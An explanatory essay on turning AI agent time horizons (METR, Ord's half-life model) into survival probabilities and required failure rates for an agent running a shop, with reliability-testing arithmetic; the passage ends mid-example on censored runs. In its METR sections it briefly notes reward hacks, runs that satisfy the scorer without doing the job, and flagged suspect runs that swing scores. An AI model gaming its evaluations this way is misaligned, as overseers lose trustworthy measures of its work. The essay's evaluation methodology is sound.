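# Estimating how long an AI agent can run a business unsupervised from its failure rate

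## What time horizons, failure rates and survival curves measure

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a browser or a code editor, to work through a task in many steps without a person directing each one. Agents fail more often as tasks get longer, and anyone deciding whether an agent can run a business for weeks or months needs to know how much more often. Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures the length of task that an agent can complete. Survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail, provides the concepts for extending such measurements to longer periods of work.

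Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person a 40-hour week. METR counts 167 working hours in a month, so a shop that keeps one person busy full time needs about 500 hours of work in three months, roughly twelve times as much. The agent's chance of running the shop for those three months depends on what the 40 hours measure and on how its failures are spread over the work after the first 40 hours.

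### How METR arrives at a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with a suite of 170 tasks. One of the shortest, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes a person about three seconds. One of the longer ones, rewriting a program for testing trading strategies so that it runs thirty times faster, takes eight hours.

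METR gets these times by hiring skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and timing them on the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would the ordinary mean. Where METR has no usable human times, it uses an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that this was the case for 29% of the 228 tasks in METR's later suite.

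Agents then attempt the same tasks from the same instructions. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff launch six independent runs per task (the 2025 paper had eight), and an automatic scorer marks each run a success or a failure. Reviewers check the runs for reward hacks, attempts that satisfy the scorer without doing the job, and correct the scores of any they find.

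The last step turns these marks into a curve. METR fits a logistic function of the logarithm of human time, which comes to

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^β),

where p(t) is the agent's predicted success rate on tasks that take a person t hours, T is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. At t = T the formula gives one half. The 80% horizon is the point where the same curve crosses 80%, and Kwa and colleagues found it four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. A fivefold gap corresponds to a β of about 0.86. With that slope, an agent at 50% on some length of task drops to about 36% on tasks twice as long.

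The 80% horizon is calculated from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon, not measured separately. METR points out that an agent's 80% horizon can fall when the agent improves on the hardest tasks, because a flatter curve then fits the data better. The 80% horizon is therefore a less dependable guide for someone who needs high reliability than its prominence suggests. METR publishes no 99% horizon because it has too few suitable tasks.

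The 50% is also an average over tasks. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR. For most of those tasks, the 50% chance reflects uncertainty about which kind of task comes next.

### Hours of human work

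A 40-hour time horizon is measured in human-hours, the hours a human expert would need for the work. METR says these hours measure the difficulty of the task, not how long an owner can leave an agent alone, and that an agent that completes a task is typically several times faster than a person. Human-hours therefore differ from both the hours the agent spends working and the hours that pass on the clock. An agent might finish a shop's weekly bookkeeping in minutes and then wait three days for a delivery.

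A time horizon also depends on whose working time is measured. METR times professionals who have no knowledge of the project around each task, and likens them to new hires or freelance contractors. Kwa and colleagues measured the effect of this on a small set of METR's own code changes. Outside contractors took five to eighteen times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the agents' success rates matched what the contractors' times predicted. The experiment covered only software. Still, a shopkeeper with ten years' experience who estimates that the shop takes 40 hours a week probably works faster than a newcomer would, so the same work would be longer, and therefore harder for an agent, on METR's scale.

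A time horizon measured on one kind of work may not hold for another. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has clear instructions and a checkable result. When METR applied the method elsewhere, it reported fairly similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. An agent running a shop may need that skill to order stock through suppliers' websites. The measurements are of 2025 models, so the size of the gap has probably changed since.

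### The figures as of November 2026

METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports evaluations of public models on a new suite, which includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old one. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news outlet The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

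That is about twice the pace Kwa and colleagues originally found, which was a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, for 2019 to 2025. METR (2026) moved to the 228-task suite in January and estimated a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023.

Trends of this kind are more robust than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through METR's calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but the horizons shifted by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were off by as much as people typically differ from one another. With an error that large, a horizon of one 40-hour work week could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

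Time horizon estimates are least reliable for long tasks. The January suite held 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. By spring the best agents succeeded on most of the suite's tasks, so few remained that could distinguish between them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR eventually labeled any measurement above 16 hours on that suite unreliable.

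Scoring decisions could matter even more than sampling error. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports three estimates of the model's time horizon from the same runs: 11.3 hours if METR counts the attempts it flagged for suspect behaviour as failures, 71 hours if it drops them, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR considered none of the three robust. The November suite has the longer tasks that the old one lacked, but most of its human completion times are estimates, as Faisal notes, so "about a work week" is best read as a rough figure.

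The same update showed weaker results on work with slow or unclear feedback. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was graded "borderline above the bar" on this task, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One explanation in the article is that developers train models by trial and error against automatic checks, which suits coding and mathematics but is hard to do where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Much of running a shop is slow to confirm, since a shopkeeper may learn only in January whether the autumn order was a good one.

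Company data point the same way. OpenAI reported that week that its models do less well on tasks its employees give them than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) tries to estimate the gap from figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal reports the internal horizons as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google, while the extrapolated horizons were roughly nine hours and six hours. Naam's ratios compare an extrapolated number with a measured one, on different tasks, so errors in either number affect them. Even a gap a quarter as large would matter more to a shop owner than the confidence interval around a benchmark figure.

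### Survival curves and failure rates

A time horizon is one point on a survival curve, and the question of how long an agent can run a shop is about a point much further along. Survival analysis has standard definitions for describing the whole curve, and light bulbs are a useful example of how those definitions fit together.

If 1,000 bulbs are switched on at the same moment, the share still burning after t hours is the survival curve, S(t). It starts at 1 and never rises. The failure rate, or hazard, λ(t), is the chance per unit of time that a bulb still burning at hour t burns out in the next moment. It covers only bulbs still burning because the others cannot fail again. In symbols, λ(t) = −S′(t)/S(t), which is the speed at which the survival curve is falling divided by its height at that time.

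Adding up the failure rate over time gives the cumulative failure rate, H(t), which is the area under λ from 0 to t. Since −S′(t)/S(t) is also the slope of −ln S(t), and S(0) = 1, that area equals −ln S(t). Hence

S(t) = exp(−H(t)).

Suppose the bulbs fail at a rate of 0.0001 per hour for the first 1,000 hours, then at 0.0005 per hour for the next 1,000 as the filaments thin. The first stretch adds 0.1 to H and leaves about 905 bulbs burning. The second adds 0.5, which brings H to 0.6 and leaves about 549. H can exceed 1 because it is not a probability. At H = 2, about 135 bulbs would still be burning.

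For an agent, each run corresponds to a bulb, and time is measured in human-hours of work. Burning out corresponds to a fatal failure, which is an error that ends the run or forces a human to step in. Errors that the agent notices and repairs don't count. S(t) is then the chance that the agent gets through t human-hours of a business's work without a fatal failure.

METR's curve p(t) falls from 1 towards 0 like a survival curve, but it comes from different observations. METR's data record whether each run succeeded and how long the task takes a human. They don't record when a run went wrong. The points on p(t) at two hours and eight hours also come from different tasks. Reading p(t) as S(t) therefore assumes that an agent is about as likely to go wrong in the first two hours of an eight-hour task as in a complete two-hour task. Every estimate that starts from a published time horizon makes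 this assumption, which may be roughly true of some work.

Survival analysis can also improve estimates of how long tasks take people. If a light bulb is still burning when a test stops, its lifetime is unknown but longer than the test. Statisticians call such an observation censored and use the partial information it provides. A person who gives up on a task after six hours provides similar information, since the task would probably take that person more than six hours. METR leaves failed human attempts out of its averages, arguing that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. ErnestScribbler found that taking them into account raises the time horizons by 28% to 47%.

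### An agent with a 40-hour horizon

The running example here is an agent with a 50% time horizon of 40 human-hours, or one work week. GPT-6 Astra and its peers have horizons of about that length, according to press accounts of METR's November update, but the example doesn't describe any particular model. The figure is generous for an agent running a shop, because it is based on tasks with clearer instructions and quicker checks than a shop provides. Readers with a better figure for a particular agent can rescale the hours in proportion.

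If its horizon is a point on a survival curve, then S(40) = 0.5 and H(40) = ln 2, or about 0.693. The average failure rate over the 40 hours is therefore 0.0173, or 1.7%, per human-hour, whether the failures cluster early or late. The chance of lasting three months in the shop is exp(−H(500)), which the 40-hour horizon alone does not determine. If the failure rate stays constant, H grows in proportion to the hours and survival decays exponentially. The chance is higher than this if the rate falls once the agent has settled into the work, and lower if errors pile up.

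## Reading a success rate as a half-life

The simplest way to extend a survival curve past 40 hours is to assume that the failure rate never changes. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that this constant-hazard model explains METR's data. He compared an agent to a radioactive atom, which has the same chance of decaying in any second however long it has already lasted. Ord abandoned the constant rate in February 2026 after seeing a new analysis, but it is still a useful baseline for comparing other curves, and the arithmetic is simple.

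### From a chain of steps to an exponential curve

If a task consists of n steps that must all succeed, and each step independently has the same small chance e of failure, then the agent's chance of completing the task is (1 − e)^n.

A week's work in a shop, 40 human-hours, could be a chain of 160 steps of 15 minutes. If the agent has a 0.43% chance of failing at each step, its chance of getting through all 160 is 0.9957^160, or about one half.

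To move from steps to hours, let d be the time a person needs for one step. A task of t hours then has n = t/d steps. Because (1 − e)^n equals exp(n ln(1 − e)), the chance of success is

S(t) = exp(−λt), where λ = −ln(1 − e)/d.

For small e, −ln(1 − e) is almost exactly e, so λ is close to the chance of failure per step divided by the hours per step. In the example, that is 0.0043/0.25, or about 0.0173 per human-hour, which matches the 40-hour agent's average failure rate. Under the constant-hazard model, this average rate applies to every hour.

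Setting S(t) to one half gives T₅₀ = ln 2/λ. The 50% time horizon is therefore the agent's half-life, the time in which its chance of survival halves, and the curve becomes

S(t) = 0.5^(t/T₅₀).

Running the shop for three months takes 500 human-hours, or 12.5 half-lives for the 40-hour agent. Its chance of finishing without a fatal failure is 0.5^12.5, about 1 in 5,800. The average run would last 1/λ, or 58 hours, which is longer than the half-life because a few runs last much longer than the rest.

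The result does not depend on the length of the steps. If the same week is divided into five days instead of 160 quarter-hours, the agent needs an 87% chance of getting through each day, since 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.5. With 40 one-hour steps, it needs 98.3% for each. The steps can also differ in length. In Ord's example, an hour of work has the same chance of success whether one treats it as a single block, as six ten-minute pieces, or as one 20-minute piece followed by forty one-minute pieces. This is because exp(−λa) × exp(−λb) = exp(−λ(a + b)), so only the total time matters. The user therefore doesn't have to decide what counts as a "step" in running a shop, a question with no good answer.

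### Doubling the length squares the chance of success

Doubling the length of a task squares the agent's chance of success, from exp(−λt) to exp(−2λt). An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on tasks of some length succeeds 81% of the time on tasks twice as long and 66% on tasks four times as long. An agent that starts at 50% drops to 25% and then to about 6%. Doubling the length roughly doubles the chance of failure when reliability is high, and removes most of the remaining chance of success when reliability is below 50%.

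Errors in the half-life grow in the same way. In ErnestScribbler's check of METR's method, a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours if the human times were badly off. The chance of success over 500 hours is about 1 in 43 with a half-life of 92 hours, and less than 1 in 400 million with a half-life of 17 hours. A three-month estimate based on a single time horizon is therefore very uncertain.

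Ord uses the squaring rule to explain why an agent that can do an eight-hour task by METR's measure can't necessarily do a 16-hour task, even one that looks like two eight-hour tasks in a row. Under the constant-hazard model, it can attempt the longer task but has to succeed twice. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. For the 40-hour agent, the chances are 87% and 76%.

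Some of a shop's work does not form a chain of this kind. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could work on them at the same time. Replies to customers are mostly like the maths problems, because a bad answer to one customer usually doesn't harm the others, and an owner could put up with several a week. Planning stock for the season is closer to what METR means by a long task, such as debugging a complex system where each fix reveals a new problem. The squaring rule applies to work in which any one failure ruins the whole, so someone who applies it to every email will underestimate the agent.

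### What "memoryless" means

Under the constant-hazard model, an agent's chance of lasting another b hours does not depend on how long it has already run. For an agent that has lasted a hours, that chance is S(a + b)/S(a), which equals S(b). Statisticians call this property memorylessness, and the exponential is the only continuous survival curve that has it. The half-life is therefore the median remaining lifetime from any starting point. An agent with a 40-hour half-life that has run the shop for ten 40-hour weeks without a fatal failure has a 50% chance of getting through the eleventh, the same chance it had of getting through the first.

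Ten good weeks don't lower an agent's failure rate, but they give its owner good reason to trust it more. An agent with a 40-hour half-life gets through ten 40-hour weeks only about once in 1,000 attempts, so a clean record of that length is strong evidence that the half-life was longer than 40 hours all along.

Ord remarks that memorylessness would be surprising in an agent that reasons. A person running a shop learns the suppliers' habits and the customers' complaints, so we would expect them to make fewer mistakes over time. An agent's notes, however, could fill up with outdated or wrong entries, which would make mistakes more common. The failure rate stays constant only if such effects are absent or cancel out.

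The formula measures time in human-hours, so an agent accumulates no risk while it waits for a delivery, and one that finishes a week of human work in an afternoon accumulates a week's risk that afternoon.

### Horizons at 80%, 90% and 99%

Someone who hires an agent to run a business will rarely accept a 50% chance of failure. The constant-hazard model converts the 50% horizon into a horizon at any other reliability p. Solving exp(−λT) = p gives T = −ln(p)/λ, and dividing by the same expression for one half gives

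T_p / T₅₀ = ln(p)/ln(0.5).

The table below gives the formula's results for the 40-hour agent. The last three columns show how many times the 50% horizon must double before the horizon at the higher reliability reaches 40 hours, and how long that would take at each of two doubling times.

| Reliability | Share of the 50% horizon | Horizon of the 40-hour agent | Doublings needed | At 7 months per doubling | At 3.6 months per doubling |
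|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 12.9 hours | 1.6 | 11 months | 6 months |
| 90% | 0.15 | 6.1 hours | 2.7 | 19 months | 10 months |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 35 minutes | 6.1 | 43 months | 22 months |
| 99.9% | 0.00144 | 3.5 minutes | 9.4 | 66 months | 34 months |

An agent with a 50% chance of completing a week's work thus has a 99% chance only on work that takes a person about half an hour. Raising that to 99.9% shortens the work to about three minutes, because when the chance of failure is small, it is roughly proportional to the length of the task.

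When Ord wrote, METR's published doubling time was seven months. At that rate, he estimated, going from 50% to 80% success on tasks of the same length would take about one year, reaching 90% about two, 99% about four and 99.9% about six. Progress has been faster since. Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months, and METR's January estimate for models since 2024 is 89 days. At METR's newer rate, the six doublings between the 50% and the 99% horizon take 18 months. The number of doublings is the same at any rate, so faster progress shortens the wait for a reliable agent without narrowing the gap between the task lengths it completes half the time and those it completes nearly always.

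The conversion to months also requires the horizons at all reliabilities to grow at the same pace. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, almost exactly as fast as the 50% horizon. In the website version of the essay, Ord explains that dividing the failure rate by some factor at every point of the curve multiplies every horizon by that factor, and that nothing else lengthens all horizons in the same proportion. So if the 50% and 80% horizons double together, agents' failure rates are halving at every point of the curve. This holds for any survival curve, exponential or not. No trend is available for the 99% horizon, though METR expects it to look similar.

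### The evidence for a constant rate

Ord tested the idea against a chart in which Kwa and colleagues show how the success rates of six agents decline with task length. METR's fitted curves are log-logistic, and they look S-shaped because the chart's time axis is logarithmic. An exponential curve also looks S-shaped on such an axis, and Ord drew one over each of the six. Ord judged that the exponentials fitted better than METR's curves for some agents, worse for others, and about as well overall.

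Ord judged that the two curves fit about equally well and preferred the exponential because it is simpler. It has one adjustable number, the half-life, while METR's curve has two. Any other curve would also imply that the failure rate changes systematically as the work goes on, which Ord did not think the data justified. Ord compared the curves by eye, without a statistical test, called the results "merely suggestive", and asked for a formal analysis. The comparison is also weak evidence about very long work, because only 14 of the 170 tasks in METR's suite at the time took people eight hours or more.

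Ord's one numerical check used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio is 0.25, whereas a constant failure rate implies 0.32, which would put the 80% horizon at 19 minutes. Ord considered the four-minute gap to be within the margin of error, which is reasonable for a single agent.

However, other agents depart from a constant failure rate in the same direction. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which gives ratios between 0.17 and 0.25. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's 80% horizon for GPT-5 as 25 minutes, a ratio of 0.18, where a constant rate would imply 44 minutes. These results are not fully independent, because METR tested the agents on largely the same tasks, and an unusual set of tasks would shift all the ratios together.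 Still, agents fail on short tasks more often than their half-lives imply.

The half-life a user calculates therefore depends on which point of METR's curve they use. Suppose the 40-hour agent has an 80% horizon of eight hours, a fifth of its 50% horizon. A constant failure rate that passes through the 80% point gives a half-life of 25 hours, not 40, and the chance of three months without a fatal failure drops from 1 in 5,800 to roughly one in a million. Both chances are far too low for a shop owner, but for an agent with a half-life of several hundred hours, the same discrepancy could decide whether the plan looks feasible.

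### What a user of the half-life assumes

Using the half-life means assuming that errors are independent. But if an agent running a shop misreads a supplier's minimum order in the first week, it may get every later order wrong. If early errors make later ones more likely, the failure rate climbs during the run, and a half-life taken from the 50% horizon overstates the agent's chance of lasting for months.

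The chain of steps also leaves no room for repair, since any failed step fails the task. Ord inferred that if an exponential curve fits, tasks probably consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and the agents of the time were "not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes". Human success rates fell more slowly than an exponential, which seemed consistent with people being better at recovering. An exponential fit is only weak evidence of poor recovery, though, because an agent that repaired a fixed share of its errors would also have an exponential curve, with a longer half-life.

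Transcripts are better evidence of whether agents recover from mistakes than the shape of a curve. Kwa and colleagues classified 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. GPT-4 failed 12 times by repeating an action that had already failed, while o1 did so twice. Failures from giving up too early rose from eight to 16, but o1's failures came from harder tasks, so the two sets are not strictly comparable. Agents were already getting better at changing course when Ord wrote, even if they still made fatal errors.

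Reading a success rate as a half-life also assumes that every hour of human work is equally hard for the agent. This is hard to reconcile with GPT-5's results on tasks near its horizon, about two thirds of which it either completed in every run or failed in every run. If each run were a coin toss, six runs would all end the same way on only about one task in 32. Ord acknowledges in a footnote to his essay that a mixture of easier and harder tasks can make a constant failure rate look like a falling one, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) examines this in detail.

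*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) uses the same exponential curve as a null model, the simplest hypothesis to test others against, for problems that combine mathematics with programming. The reasoning is again that a long chain of steps is correct only if it contains no irrecoverable mistake. The curve comes with a similar warning here, because many of these problems depend on finding one correct simplification, after which little can go wrong. A person may spend most of an hour looking for that idea, and an agent that has it immediately faces almost none of the risk that the curve assigns to an hour of work. Some of a shop's work is of this type, such as working out why sales have dropped.

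Finally, a half-life describes the tasks it was measured on. Ord made no claim beyond METR's suite and listed three ways it might be unrepresentative: a program could score every task, the agents did not have to deal with other agents, and limits on resources were loose. A shop has customers and suppliers, some of whom may use agents of their own, and a bank balance that can run out. Kwa and colleagues also found that agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length. A shop owner therefore needs a half-life measured on shop work, with failures the owner has defined in advance.

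## Working out the failure rate a business needs

How low an agent's failure rate must be depends on what the owner counts as a failure, how they measure time, and what chance of failure they will accept. The calculation takes one line, but these choices can change the half-life the agent needs by a factor of more than a thousand.

### What counts as fatal

METR's tasks have a scoring program that determines whether a run failed, but a shop does not. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), leaves the definition of failure to the engineer and the customer. The customer in this case is the shop's owner, who could count only insolvency, add breaches of the law, or count every time a person had to step in.

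Insolvency is the easiest failure to check, because you only need to know whether the agent can pay its bills. But it shows up late. An agent that signs a ruinous lease in week two may keep paying its bills until week twenty, and a trial that ends in week ten will count as a success.

A breach of the law may go unnoticed. A shop that misses a tax filing or makes a false claim about a product can trade for months before anyone finds out, and some breaches may never be found. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a book chapter on safety-critical software, points out that a clean record is meaningful only if the method of detecting failures is perfect. For a shop, someone who knows the law would have to audit the agent's records. Without an audit, a year with no known breach is weak evidence that the agent obeyed the law.

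Counting every human rescue as a failure comes closest to what "unsupervised" means, and the calculations below use this definition. The count depends on the rescuer, though, because a nervous owner steps in over an odd-looking price, while a relaxed one waits to see whether the item sells. The owner can limit this problem by listing routine human actions in advance, such as unpacking deliveries or signing documents that legally need a person's signature, and counting every other intervention as a failure.

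An agent's estimated chance of running a business without failure depends on what counts as failure. Suppose an agent becomes insolvent at a rate of 0.5% per month, breaks the law at 1%, and needs rescuing for other reasons at 9%. If the causes are independent, their rates add up to 10.5%, which gives a 90% chance of getting through the month. If only insolvency counts as failure, the chance is 99.5%.

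Reporting the 99.5% and treating the rescues separately can make the agent look safer than it would be alone. NIST recommends analysing each type of failure separately, treating a run that ended for another reason as if the test had stopped at that point. But this works only if the types of failure are independent, and an owner often steps in because the money is running out. The rescued runs would then include most of those that would have become insolvent.

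The opposite mistake is to treat every benchmark failure as fatal. METR marks a run as failed if the result is wrong, but a shop can survive many wrong results. The 40-hour agent fails at a rate of 1.7% per human-hour on METR's scale. Its chance of getting through a 160-hour month is 6% if all of those failures are fatal to the shop, but 87% if only one in twenty is. The share of failures that are fatal is therefore one of the most important numbers in the estimate, and an owner can get it only from records of what went wrong in real shops.

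How much trouble a rescue is also affects how the owner should state the requirement. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes several measures. A rate of failures suits a system that controls a dangerous process continuously, and a probability of failure on demand suits an emergency shutdown system, which only has to work when called on. A probability of surviving a mission suits work with a natural length, and availability, the share of time a system is working, suits something like an airline's booking system. An owner who lives above the shop and can fix most problems in ten minutes might reasonably ask for fewer than one rescue a month, but one who is leaving for three months needs a probability of surviving that whole period.

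### Which clock to use

An estimate based on a time horizon has to measure the business's work in human-hours. A vending machine is open for 720 hours in a 30-day month, but choosing its stock, ordering, setting prices and answering complaints might take a person an hour a day, or 30 human-hours a month. The 40-hour agent has a 59% chance of getting through that work. Using 720 hours by mistake would give a chance of about 1 in 262,000.

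Other risks depend on calendar time. Rent falls due, suppliers go bankrupt and competitors cut their prices whether the agent is working or idle. A third option is to count decisions, which makes sense when a few moments carry most of the danger. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of flight-control software. Its risk of a safety-related failure is highest at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may be more sensible than a rate per hour. For a shop, the risky moments are large supplier orders, leases and tax returns. If a shop places 20 large orders a month and nothing else can ruin it, a 90% chance of surviving each month allows a fatal mistake in about one order in 190. Many owners will find that easier to judge than a rate per hour, because they can read through 190 old orders.

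A failure rate per human-hour of work can be converted into a rate per calendar month only if the amount of work per month is steady. If the Christmas season triples the work in December, that month carries three times the usual risk of failures that depend on the amount of work, but only the usual risk of failures that depend on calendar time. Where both kinds of risk matter, the owner can calculate the expected number of fatal failures from each and add them.

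Using human-hours also requires deciding whether a month of trading is one long task or many short ones. By the standard METR applies to its 1,000 maths problems, it is a mixture. Customer replies are separate chores that many people could share, but each stock order depends on the bank balance, shelf space, last week's sales and what the agent has already promised suppliers.

The owner can leave a chore out of the calculation if a mistake in it can't put the shop out of business. Suppose a manager spends 100 of 160 monthly hours on such chores. The remaining 60 hours are one and a half half-lives for an agent with a 40-hour half-life, so it has a 35% chance of completing them without a failure. This adjustment overlaps with the one for the share of failures that are fatal, so applying both in full would discount the harmless errors twice.

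If a mistake on any chore could put the shop out of business, splitting the month into short tasks doesn't help, because the agent still has to avoid a fatal mistake in every one. Under the constant-hazard model, the agent's chance of getting through the month is 6% either way. METR's fitted curve, with a slope of 0.86, gives 23% for one 160-hour task and about 1 in 700 for 160 one-hour tasks that must all succeed. The gap is large because agents fail on short tasks more often than a constant rate implies, so the curve and the definition of one task have to be chosen together.

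### From a survival target to a failure rate

Once the owner has chosen a period T and an acceptable chance p of getting through it, the required failure rate follows from the exponential survival formula:

λ = −ln(p)/T.

For a 90% chance of getting through a full-time manager's month of 160 hours without a fatal failure, an agent needs a failure rate of at most −ln(0.9) / 160 = 0.105 / 160 = 0.00066 per human-hour, or one fatal failure per 1,519 hours. The corresponding half-life is 1,519 × ln 2, or 1,053 hours.

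The table gives the average number of human-hours per fatal failure, followed by the half-life, for three sizes of business and for three months of the manager's work. The 720-hour business needs a person's attention day and night, like a busy telephone support line. The last column gives the 40-hour agent's chance of getting through the period.

| Work to get through | 50% survival | 90% survival | 99% survival | The 40-hour agent |
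|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending machine, one month (30 hours) | 43 h; half-life 30 h | 285 h; half-life 197 h | 2,985 h; half-life 2,069 h | 59% |
| Full-time manager, one month (160 hours) | 231 h; half-life 160 h | 1,519 h; half-life 1,053 h | 15,920 h; half-life 11,035 h | 6% |
| Round-the-clock work, one month (720 hours) | 1,039 h; half-life 720 h | 6,834 h; half-life 4,737 h | 71,639 h; half-life 49,657 h | 1 in 262,000 |
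| Full-time manager, three months (480 hours) | 692 h; half-life 480 h | 4,556 h; half-life 3,158 h | 47,760 h; half-life 33,104 h | 1 in 4,096 |

The half-life has to be 6.6 times the length of the period for 90% survival and 69 times for 99% survival. These multiples are the same for every business, so an owner can multiply them by the monthly hours instead of using the table. They assume a constant failure rate and change if the rate varies. In either case, the average failure rate over a period T has to be −ln(p)/T for a survival probability of p.

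Only the vending machine is within the 40-hour agent's reach, and even there the agent fails in four months out of ten. To run it at 90%, the agent's half-life would have to grow fivefold. The manager's month would need a 26-fold increase, which is between four and five doublings. (Earlier estimates for three months in the shop used METR's 167-hour month, which makes 500 hours and a chance of 1 in 5,800. Four 40-hour weeks to the month give 480.)

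A monthly target can easily be too low for a longer absence. An agent with a 90% chance of getting through each month has a 73% chance of getting through three months and a 28% chance of getting through a year. To have a 90% chance of getting through three months, it needs a 96.5% chance each month.

If the 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours, as in ErnestScribbler's check, the agent's chance of running the vending machine for a month without a failure is between 29% and 80%. For the manager's month, the range is 0.15% to 30%. Even 30% is too low to leave a full-time shop to this agent for a month, unless most of its failures turn out to be harmless. The range for the vending machine is too wide to decide whether to leave it to the agent.

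### How long a clean run has to be

Time horizons are measured on METR's tasks, so an owner will want to confirm the failure rate by running the agent in the actual business. If the agent's true monthly survival rate is p, its chance of getting through n months without a fatal failure is p^n. For p = 0.9, this is 5% after about 28 months, so 28 months without a fatal failure shows with about 95% confidence that monthly survival is above 90%. Showing that it is above 99% with the same confidence takes 298 months without a fatal failure, or almost 25 years.

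These figures are the same for every business because the hours of work in a month cancel out. Both owners need 28 clean months, though that is about 850 human-hours for the vending machine and 20,500 for the round-the-clock business. Counting decisions instead of hours doesn't shorten the wait. Showing that the agent makes at most one fatal mistake in 190 orders takes about 570 clean orders, which is again 28 months at 20 orders a month.

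The factor of three between 190 and 570 holds in general, and statisticians call it the rule of three. The chance of no failures in N hours at a rate λ is exp(−λN), which equals 5% when λN is 2.996, or about 3. So after N hours without a failure, the owner can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/N. If an agent has worked 600 human-hours in a shop without a fatal failure, the owner can be 95% confident that its rate is below one per 200 hours and its half-life is at least 139 hours. At that confidence, the lower bound on its chance of getting through the next 160-hour month without a fatal failure is still only 45%.

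A single fatal failure during the test raises the test time needed for 90% confidence from 28 months to 45. Instead of running the longer test, the owner can accept less confidence. STAT T&E COE (2013), a guide to testing for US defence programmes, describes a "three times rule", which means testing for three times the required average time between failures and allowing one failure. This gives 80% confidence. For example, a drone that must average 100 hours between failures passes if it fails no more than once in 300 hours.

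Good agents can also fail these tests. The test is designed so that an agent whose monthly survival is exactly 90% has only a 5% chance of a clean 28 months. To have an 80% chance of passing, an agent needs a monthly survival of about 99.2%. An owner who plans such a test should therefore expect to reject many agents that would have done well enough.

Other fields have faced the same difficulty at much lower failure rates. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that autonomous vehicles would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. Littlewood and Strigini studied a command and control system whose developers fixed faults as testing revealed them. Reaching an average time to failure of 289 took 22 times that long in testing, and reaching 1,054 took 70 times that long, because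 the common faults appeared first, leaving the rare ones. An owner who corrects the agent's instructions after each failure can likewise expect each further improvement to take longer to find and confirm.

A clean record gives little information about the failure rate because, as NIST explains, the precision of the estimate depends on the number of failures observed. A test in which five of ten units fail gives more information than one in which two of 1,000 do. One way to get more failures is to make the test harsher, for example by giving the agent unreliable suppliers and a small bank balance. But the result is hard to convert back to normal conditions, because NIST warns that harsher conditions speed up different types of failure by different factors. A shop that goes bankrupt five times as fast under stress may not break the law five times as often.

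### Counting runs that stop before they fail

Trials rarely last until every agent has failed. Suppose an owner starts ten copies of an agent in ten similar shops and stops the trial after three months, or 480 human-hours. By then, three copies have failed, at 60, 210 and 400 hours, and the other seven are still running.

The seven runs are censored, like the light bulb that is still burning when the test stops. Under a constant failure rate, the correct estimate divides the number of failures by all the hours that the copies worked, including the hours of those that never failed:

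3 / (60 + 210 + 400 + 7 × 480) = 3/4,030, or one per 1,343 hours.

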